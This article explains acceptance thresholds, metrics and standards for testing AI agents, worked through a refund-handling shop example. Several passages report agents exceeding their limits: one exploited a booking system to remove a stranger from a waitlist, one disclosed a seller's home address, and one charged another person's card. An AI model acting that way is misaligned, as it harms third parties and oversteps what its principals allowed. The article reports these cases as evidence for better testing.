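# Acceptance thresholds and testing standards for AI agents

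## What an acceptance threshold is, and the steps from a test to a certificate

An acceptance threshold is the test result that a system must reach before an organisation uses it. Makers of pipes, electrical appliances and aircraft have used such thresholds for decades, but they are still new for AI agents, which are programs that take actions on someone's behalf. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guideline from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for software that runs on large language models (LLMs), describes the threshold as "akin to the passing mark". According to IMDA, each organisation has to set its own threshold because no single one could suit every application. A medical diagnosis tool, for example, needs a different level of accuracy from a tool that answers general customer enquiries.

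A pass mark or a score of 98% means little unless the reader knows what the system had to get right, which cases it was tested on, and who scored the results.

### AI agents and their trajectories

AI agents have no universally accepted definition, as IMDA acknowledges in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Here, "AI agent" and "agentic system" both mean software that is built on a language model and that plans, uses tools and acts over several steps to reach a goal. A chatbot that only answers questions also has a model, instructions and perhaps a memory, but it lacks the tools an agent uses to write to a database, move money or send a message.

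An online shop might use an agent to handle its 10,000 refund requests a month. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, issues or declines the refund, and emails the customer. It can read orders, write to the payment system and send email. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it may do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). Both matter to a tester. An agent that may pay out up to $100 on its own but must ask staff about larger refunds needs different tests from an agent with no limit, even if both run the same model.

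An agent's trajectory is the record of everything it does in one run, including its tool calls, the data it reads and the actions it takes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the shop, the email promising a refund is part of the trajectory, and the entry in the payment system is the outcome.

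A chatbot can be tested by sending it questions and grading its answers, but an agent also needs an environment to act in. For the shop, this means a working copy of the order system, a payment system that moves no real money, and a customer to talk to. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind for customer service. A language model plays the customer, the agent gets tools and a written policy, and at the end a program compares the database with the state it should be in. IMDA recommends that the test environment mirror real use as closely as possible, but cautions that an untested agent with realistic tools may affect real systems.

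A check of the final database isn't enough, because an agent can take improper steps and still reach the right final state. The refund agent might open a dozen other customers' orders before paying the right sum to the right person, and the check would miss this because reading an order doesn't change it. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reported a broadly similar real case. A user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who looked only at the user's own booking would have missed the damage. This is why Singapore's newer starter kit, which is for agents, covers the steps an agent takes as well as the result.

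Long tasks add another difficulty, because an early mistake can make the final result wrong. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at the first step, the customer gets the wrong refund even if every later step is correct. Agents also vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so one successful run on either task is weak evidence. Chatbots vary too, but a person can read a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, whereas the refund agent has already sent the money.

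Graders can also be too strict about how an agent completes a task. In a flight-booking problem from the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers the model's answer better for the user than the expected one. The airline might disagree, as might a shop whose refund agent found loopholes for customers, so someone has to decide what counts as success before anyone can measure it.

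### The chain from a property to a certificate

Other industries have long had a process for turning a wish, such as "the pipe should not burst", into a document that a buyer can rely on. The process is called conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the water pipe as its example. A performance standard for pipes might give the pressure that a pipe must withstand and a method for testing whether a sample withstands it. The maker may use any material that passes. For an agent, the same reasoning gives a chain of seven links: property, metric, test method, threshold, decision rule, competent assessor and certificate. The figures for the shop below are invented.

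The property is whatever the shop cares about, such as refunds following its policy and customers' data staying private. If the list of properties is incomplete, the result can give false comfort even if every other step is done perfectly. Carnahan and Phelps mention a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the electrical cord but not the heating element. The shop's list could well leave out the refund agent's mailbox in the same way. Chee reported that Meta's Muse agent, while handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace, shared the seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge. A test that covered only the terms of the sale would have missed this.

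A metric turns the property into a quantity, such as the share of requests in which both the decision and the amount match the policy. Without one, two managers can read the same hundred trajectories, disagree about whether the agent "handles refunds well", and have no way to settle it. A metric can also be too crude. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that an average success rate treats a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure.

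The next step is to define the test method, which covers the cases, the environment, the number of runs and the evaluator (the person, program or model that decides whether a run succeeded). The shop might take 200 past requests, have experienced staff write down the right decision for each, and run the agent on them in its copy of the order system. Anthropic describes suitable checks for a refund case. One program confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund processed. Another confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the payment to 100 or less and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns of conversation. A language model grades the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation. If the shop skips this step and just asks suppliers for their success rates, it cannot compare the answers, because one supplier's 98% may come from simple returns and another's from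 disputed ones.

The threshold is the value the metric has to reach. If the shop chooses 98% and handles 10,000 requests a month, it is accepting up to 200 wrong decisions a month, a number worth reporting alongside the percentage. The shop may also add a hard gate, which is a threshold for severe failures that good scores elsewhere can't offset. For example, the agent must never pay a refund during the test to someone who did not place the order. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety scores out of their overall average for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. A team that runs the test before setting a threshold will be tempted to accept whatever the agent scored.

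Suppose the agent gets 196 of the 200 cases right, which is exactly 98%. Whether it passes depends on the decision rule, which turns a measured value and its uncertainty into pass or fail. A lenient rule accepts a measured 98%, while a strict rule requires evidence that the long-run rate is at least 98%. A score of 196 out of 200 is not enough evidence, because an agent with a long-run rate of only 97% would score 196 or better in about 28% of tests this size. That agent would make 300 wrong decisions a month. Unless someone fixes the rule in advance, two honest assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same result.

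A competent assessor can build the test cases, check the evaluator against human judgement, and notice when the test answers have been included in the agent's instructions. The assessor may be the supplier, the shop or an outside firm. A competent assessor is not necessarily independent. The supplier's engineers, for example, may know the agent best but also have the most to gain from a pass. An assessor who lacks competence can produce a wrong score that looks the same as a correct one.

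The certificate, finally, is an independent body's written statement that the requirements have been met. It should identify the version of the agent and its operating conditions, which are the tasks, users, tools, permissions and safeguards for which the result is meant to hold. The shop needs a certificate, or something like it, when it buys the agent from a supplier and cannot repeat the tests, but it could manage without one if it built and tested the agent itself. A certificate goes out of date when the supplier changes the model or the shop rewrites its policy, because the result then applies to an earlier version of the agent. Carnahan and Phelps use the term surveillance for the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid.

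### Testing, certification and accreditation

Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing, and it can produce a number without deciding whether the thing passes. Certification, according to *Conformity assessment* from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is written assurance from an independent body that the thing meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anything itself. If the supplier of the refund agent vouches for its own product, it issues a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps consider that adequate where the consequences of a failure are low, or where penalties and recalls work.

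Accreditation formally recognizes that a tester or certifier is competent for a stated kind of work. In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, accredited its first five AI testing companies. The accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific testing competencies, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A shop could hire one of these companies and receive a careful test report without getting a certificate for its agent.

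### Guidelines, benchmarks, standards and laws

A guideline is advice, and both of Singapore's starter kits belong here. A shop may follow one in part or ignore it.

A benchmark is a ready-made test. IMDA describes it as a dataset of test tasks, a metric and an evaluator, which do not include a pass mark. A supplier's advertised benchmark score shows the shop how the agent did on someone else's questions, but the shop must still decide whether those questions resemble its own refund requests and what score would be good enough.

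A technical standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. It may cover a product, the method of testing it, the conduct of the certifier or the way a company runs itself. In the last case, a certificate is evidence about the company's management and doesn't give a success rate for any agent. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explains that, under world trade law, compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory, while compliance with a standard is voluntary. A standard can still become binding if a law or contract requires it.

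### Acceptance thresholds and capability thresholds

The companies that develop the most advanced models use the word "threshold" in another sense. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model, for instance at breaking into computer networks, that requires the developer to add safeguards. Reaching one is a problem for the developer, whereas the shop hopes its agent will reach the acceptance threshold.

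The tests also differ in which error is harmful, since the danger is overrating the agent in an acceptance test and underrating the model in a capability test. Underrating can happen if the testers give the model poor tools or too few attempts. Neither result can substitute for the other, because the model inside the refund agent may be far past a capability threshold for hacking and still misread a 30-day return rule.

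### What "finalised" means, and where things stand

A standard is final once the responsible body has formally approved and published it. At ISO, the last draft goes to all member bodies for a two-month yes-or-no vote. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. A draft that fails goes back to the committee. Until publication, companies that build to a draft risk the text changing. "Version 1.0" of IMDA's first starter kit is a finished guideline, not a final standard. IMDA published it after taking comments from more than 60 companies, and calls it a first step towards codifying standards.

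As of December 2026, an organisation that wants to test an agent can follow voluntary guidance and, in Singapore, hire an accredited company. It still largely chooses its own pass mark. Formal standards are less developed. In February, Teo (2026) said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that agents would eventually need standards for what is good enough, and that these were "still very early days". Singapore has since published its starter kit for agents, which is guidance rather than a standard.

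## What can be measured in an agent: success, consistency, conduct and severity

Two refund agents that both get 98% of requests right can still differ in most of the ways a shop cares about. One may give a different answer when the same customer asks again, read other people's orders while handling a request, or make its mistakes on the largest refunds. Testers have metrics for all of this, but each metric is misleading in some fairly ordinary case, and a shop should know that case before it sets a pass mark.

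### Task success and its unit

The task success rate is the number of tasks an agent completes correctly divided by the number of tasks in the test. A supplier who advertises 99% may instead be reporting the success rate per step. If a task takes n steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the agent would complete about 61% of 50-step tasks (0.99^50) and about 92% of eight-step tasks. If a refund takes eight steps, the shop would have some 770 faulty refunds a month.

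Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.5%, and it completes 50 steps about 78% of the time. An agent that builds on an early error tends to concentrate its errors in the same few runs. Nobody knows the mix of these behaviors in advance, so it is better to measure success on whole tasks than to calculate it from per-step rates.

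Time can also serve as the unit. The shop's 10,000 requests a month come to about 14 an hour around the clock. If the agent decides 98% of requests correctly, roughly 76% of hours pass without a wrong decision. The shop's losses depend on how many requests the agent gets wrong, so the request is the sensible unit for its pass mark.

Handovers to staff make it harder to choose the denominator for a success rate. Suppose the agent passes 3,000 awkward requests to staff and gets 6,930 of the other 7,000 right. It has succeeded on 99% of the requests it handled itself and on 69% of those it received. An agent can raise the first figure by handing over more awkward requests, so the shop needs to see the share of requests handed over alongside that figure.

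### Consistency

Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k, along with τ-bench, to measure how consistently an agent succeeds. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If attempts are independent and the agent succeeds on task i with probability p_i, pass^k is the average of p_i^k. Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can therefore have different scores. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%.

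A similar-looking metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep the one that works. It doesn't suit a task like issuing refunds, because a shop can't pay eight refunds and then keep only the correct one.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a research organisation that tests advanced AI, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

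In a shop where each customer writes in once, agents with the same average success rate will make about the same number of wrong decisions each month. Consistency still matters for repair, because the shop can find the tenth of requests on which the second agent always fails and send them to staff, while the first agent's errors could turn up anywhere. It also matters for fairness. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two, and they note that legal trouble could follow if two customers compared their outcomes.

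Customers ask again when they are refused. If the agent wrongly approves an ineligible request one time in ten, a customer who tries eight times has a 57% chance of getting the money.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different formula, which they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task every time would therefore have perfect outcome consistency, so the metric can't serve as a pass mark on its own. The score also varies little at the success rates that matter to the shop. For an agent that averages 98%, it cannot fall below 0.92, however the errors are spread across tasks.

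### Conduct along the trajectory

A conduct metric is the share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule on a stated list. The rules cover which tools it may use, whose data it may touch, what it must check first and when it must ask for confirmation. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence so far on why testers have to look for such breaches separately. In its opening example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success, and the database ends in a valid state. The agent's instructions required it to identify the user, and the booking tool accepted a reservation number, but no document stated that the reservation had to belong to that user.

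AgenTest is a program that finds rules of this sort and tests whether an agent follows them. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, adds rules that anyone in the industry would take for granted, and rewrites each rule as a condition, a request and a required behaviour. In the bag example, the condition is that the reservation belongs to someone else, the request is to change it, and the required behaviour is to refuse. The program then builds a database in which the condition holds, has a simulated customer make the request over several turns, and inspects the whole trajectory. Ordinary code checks tool calls, values and the order of events, while a language model judges the parts that depend on conversation, such as whether the customer really agreed.

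Quan and colleagues applied this to the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, running each agent on two inexpensive models. They obtained 551 rules, judged 88% of them correct on review, and could build tests for 504. The agents broke 89 rules with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. About 60% of the faulty runs could not be detected from the final database. In around 40% the database had not changed at all, and in the other undetectable runs it had changed to a state that an agent that followed the rules could also have produced. The benchmark's own 278 tasks, which rely mainly on the final state, exposed 5 broken rules with DeepSeek and 8 with Qwen.

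Such a test gives the shop a list of rules that the agent can be led to break, but these counts aren't failure rates for everyday use. When the simulated customer simply made the request, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 rules. The other 83 appeared after the testers had the customer do things like supply a false premise, agree before hearing the details, or narrowly miss an eligibility condition. Real customers do all of these, but nobody knows how often, so the share of faulty runs in the test (7.7% for DeepSeek) doesn't predict the share of refunds that will be faulty.

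A plain count of violations also treats minor and serious violations alike. All three agents were told never to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. With the simplest kind of customer, they broke that rule in 69% of tests on DeepSeek and 32% on Qwen. Quan and colleagues left it out of their totals because it would have added the same violation to every testing method they compared. A shop that required "no violations in 99% of runs" would fail the agents on both models over this formality, and might never check for more serious problems like the one with Bob's credit card.

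About half of the rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, and over a third of those the Qwen agents broke, appeared in neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions. Blaming the model for those violations seems unfair. The shop can write the missing rule down or, better, make the payment tool reject any order that does not belong to the customer. Quan and colleagues recommend enforcing rules in the tool wherever code can check them. They concede that their method has a gap because it tests one rule at a time, and some violations that other test suites found arose only when a customer wanted several things in one conversation.

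Some conduct checks are simpler. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a test for an agent that helps engineers find the cause of cloud outages. The test checks the trace to confirm that the agent consulted the system's architecture before it opened any logs. Similarly, a few lines of code could confirm that the shop's agent looked up the order before it paid.

A test that checks only the conversation can miss a broken tool if the agent makes up for the tool's errors. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) planted faults in copies of several agents. On average, its conversational tests caught 28 of 32 faults in the agents' instructions but only 17 of 29 faults in the tools. One reason was that the agent often worked out the right value from context and ignored the wrong one the tool returned. The customer then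 gets a correct answer, and the fault stays hidden until a request doesn't give the agent enough context to correct it.

### Severity

A severity class groups failures by the harm they do. The shop might use four classes. A clumsy email is minor, and a wrong amount that staff can correct the next day is moderate. Refunding a stranger or sending one customer's address to another is serious, because the shop can't easily undo either. Wiping the order database would be critical.

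Combining the severity classes into one score can give the same result to two agents that no shop would consider equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues weight the worst violation in each run at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its severity. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average weight of the violations that occur. Suppose one refund agent commits a low-severity violation in 10% of runs, and another commits a high-severity violation in 2.5%. Both score 0.975, but in a month of 10,000 runs the first would commit 1,000 low-severity violations and the second 250 high-severity ones.

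A separate limit for each class avoids the problem. Aviation certification, for example, sorts hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and sets a stricter probability target for each step up. The target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion per flight hour.

Small choices in how errors are sorted by severity change the result. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions labeled exposed personal data and security problems "high" and placed them at 6 to 8, but the formula counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A leaked home address therefore gets half the weight of a deleted database. That choice may be reasonable, but their finding that most violations were of low to moderate severity depends partly on it.

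Near misses are even harder to grade. In another of their examples, a caller volunteers a booking reference and the airline's agent skips the identity check. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so the run would pass if graded by its consequences. But a fraudster who guessed a booking reference would have got through in the same way. For an acceptance test, it makes more sense to class a failure by the harm it could plausibly have done, since the test customers are simulated and can't be harmed.

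### Predictability

Here, an agent is predictable if it signals when it is likely to be wrong. Testers usually ask it for a confidence between 0 and 100% and compare the answers with the results. Calibration is how well the two match on average. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 100% if every success has a higher confidence than every failure, and 50% if the confidence carries no information. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. In its original form, it is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better.

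Combining calibration and discrimination in a single Brier score can rank agents oddly. Take two agents that each get 98% of requests right. The first reports 98% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.02. The second reports 80% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and its Brier score is worse, at about 0.05. But the shop could catch all of the second agent's mistakes by sending every request below 70% to staff, about 200 a month. The first agent's confidence never varies, so it would not help catch any. For a business that wants to know which requests to check, discrimination matters far more than confidence that is accurate on average.

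Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished the task. A refund agent would already have issued the refund, so the shop would need the confidence figure before the agent pays, when it may judge itself differently.

Every model was overconfident on the customer service benchmark τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models showed any improvement, which was modest. For most models, setting aside low-confidence tasks raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than random, and their advantage was modest.

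### Reliability against capability

These results come from the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from task success. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metric | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeats each task and checks whether the result stays the same |
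| | Action mix | Compares how often each type of action occurs across runs |
| | Action order | Compares the sequence of actions across runs |
| | Resources | Measures how much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Divides accuracy under tool errors and timeouts by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Does the same with renamed fields and changed data formats |
| | Prompt | Does the same with reworded instructions |
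| Predictability | Calibration | Compares stated confidence with the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Checks whether successes carry higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Combines calibration and discrimination, rescaled so that higher is better |
| Safety | Compliance | Takes the share of tasks with no broken constraint |
| | Harm | Grades how bad the violations are when they occur |

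The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark that requires an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. It also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness set to its minimum where the model allowed this. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, changed data formats, or faults injected into a fifth of the tool calls.

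Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents were weakest on consistency. Those that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and they tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to reach a solution. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but several did worse when someone reworded the request.

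Safety improved in the newest models, which broke far fewer constraints on τ-bench. Severe violations were rare, and the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs separate attention because current models are nowhere near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. This argument is fair for GAIA but weaker for an agent that handles routine refunds at 98% or 99% accuracy, where some of the metrics are bound to be high. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, because a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

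The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. Readers of an early version found a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency, which the conference version corrects. That version includes models only up to May 2026, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

### Time horizons

METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts success from human time, and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage,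 not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

The metric's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave time horizons of around 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models' abilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

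We can estimate how long a task an agent could complete with the reliability an acceptance test demands from its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate per unit of human task time, so an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). For a horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three working days, this gives 8.7 hours at 80% success, but only 23 minutes at 99% and about 2 minutes at 99.9%. These figures are implied by the model, and nobody has measured them.

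METR's own curve has a different shape. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, so the success rate falls along an S-shaped curve when task length is plotted on a log scale. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A constant failure rate would then put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on long ones. The three-way split of its results is also evidence against a constant failure rate, under which GPT-5 should solve every two-hour task roughly half the time, with none that it always or never solves.

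The two curves diverge at high reliability. The last column below applies the slope of GPT-5's curve to a 27-hour horizon, purely for illustration.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | S-shaped curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |

METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, though it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Several of the extrapolated values above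 fall in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, where human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI.

Even the 50% figure can be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because METR's suite at the time had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Work inside companies may also be harder than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80% horizons estimated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's comparison of quite different data, but METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs.

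*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes. This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues, but much of the conflict probably comes from different uses of the word "reliability". METR's researchers use it to mean that an agent makes fewer fatal errors and so gets through longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean that an agent repeats its results and can identify its weak spots. An agent can make fewer fatal errors without improving much in this second sense.

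### Which metrics can carry a pass mark

A metric is suitable for a pass mark if a worse value always means a worse agent for the job, and if the agent can't improve its score by doing the job less well. Task success per request meets these conditions once the shop also limits how many requests the agent may hand to staff. Conduct meets them if the shop writes out its rules and sorts them by severity. The shop can then set a hard gate for serious violations and a maximum rate for minor ones. An attack success rate can also serve as a gate, though it depends on how hard the attackers try.

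A pass mark for pass^k is justified where the same task recurs and every attempt counts, such as a payroll run, or where a refused customer can keep asking. In the shop's ordinary traffic, pass^k mostly helps to explain an error rate the shop has already measured.

The shop can best test confidence scores by how well they work in use. If it sends the requests with the lowest scores to staff, it can set its threshold on the errors that remain and on the number of requests staff handle. The agent that reports 98% confidence every time would pass a test of calibration alone, even though its scores can't show which requests to send to staff.

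The remaining metrics are for diagnosis. An agent that varies the order of its steps may be harder to audit, but it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. A combined reliability score can stay level while one of its parts falls sharply. The shop can use a count of broken rules from a tool like AgenTest to decide what to repair, but the count grows as the testers become more inventive. Time horizons help someone choose which models to try, but a refund takes a person a few minutes, and the shop can't work out how often an agent will fail at refunds from a 50% success rate on day-long programming tasks.

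Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into production. They say these requirements should be stricter for agents that act more independently. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable working alone. They do not propose minimum values.

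## Where a pass mark can come from

Once an organization has chosen its metrics, it needs a pass mark for each. It can work one out from how much harm it is willing to accept, borrow one from an older safety-critical industry, base one on how well its own staff perform, or look for a law that sets one.

### Tolerable harm

Suppose the shop accepts an expected loss of $2,000 a month from each type of failure. A wrong refund costs it $40 on average, so it can accept 50 a month, or 0.5% of its 10,000 monthly requests. Disclosing a customer's personal data costs it $50,000 in compensation, legal fees and lost business, so it can accept 0.04 disclosures a month, or four per million requests. In general, the highest acceptable failure rate is the monthly loss budget divided by the cost of one failure, then divided by the number of requests a month.

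By this calculation, a 98% pass mark is too lax. The 200 errors it allows would cost $8,000 a month if all of them were wrong refunds, four times the budget. The calculation is useful because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which input to dispute. It also accounts for growth, since both limits halve if the shop's requests double and its budget stays the same.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management standards typically base their acceptance criteria on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. Developers of the most advanced models more often use capability thresholds, which serve as a proxy for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm is.

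The inputs can be uncertain, though. The shop can read the cost of a wrong refund from its accounts, but the $50,000 cost of a disclosure is a guess, and at $500,000 the limit falls to 0.4 per million. An expected loss also doesn't show how unevenly the losses arrive. An agent that exactly meets the limit of four per million has about a 38% chance of at least one disclosure within a year, and each one uses up 25 months of budget at once. A shop that could not survive that loss needs a stricter limit than the formula gives.

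The formula also doesn't produce the budget. With five types of failure, the shop is accepting losses of $10,000 a month, so the agent has to save more than that to be worth running. Some published examples don't justify the limit they use. In one from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the approved threshold of 0.25, but the example doesn't explain why 0.25 is tolerable.

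A more serious problem is that a budget for the shop's own losses puts no limit on wrongful refusals. When the agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the customer loses the money and the shop keeps it. The shop can correct this by counting its customers' losses too, but the customers still have no say in the size of the budget.

### Safety engineering

Industries that deal with explosions and crashes have had numerical targets for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is a protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. Each level has one band of failure rates for functions that act only in rare emergencies and another for functions that act often or continuously. Critical railway signalling functions often have to meet SIL 4, the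 highest level, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*.

| Level | Rare emergencies: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
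| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 |

An engineer can choose the level by working back from a tolerable rate of accidents. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator and its regulator will tolerate one rupture in 20,000 years. The valve can then be allowed to fail once in every 2,000 dangerous rises, which puts it in SIL 3. The bands are useful only after someone has decided how much harm is tolerable, so the shop can't use them to set its own tolerance.

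The shop could also pick the wrong column. The agent works around the clock, at about 14 requests an hour, so the hourly column is the closer match. In that column, the limit of four disclosures per million requests comes to about 55,000 failures per billion hours, which is too lax even for SIL 1. If the shop instead read the limit as a chance of failing when needed, it would look stricter than SIL 4.

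The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one severe accident from system faults per 10 million hours. Checking all the hazards together against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

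The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different history, in which aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million hours and the target of one was meant to make flying safer. In both versions, the famous figure comes from an accident record, a rough share of 10% and a convenient round number.

The best argument for the figure is that aircraft designed with it, and with the engineering rules that go with it, have been acceptably safe in service, which is why the FAA has kept it. The agency's guidance allows failures a hundred times more often at each lower level of severity, up to one in 10 million flight hours for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major ones.

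The shop could copy the method by starting from its present losses, deciding what share the agent may cause, and dividing that share among the types of failure. It would need a fairly complete list of those types. If it budgets for 100 and the agent can fail in 300 ways, the total loss could be three times what the shop intended.

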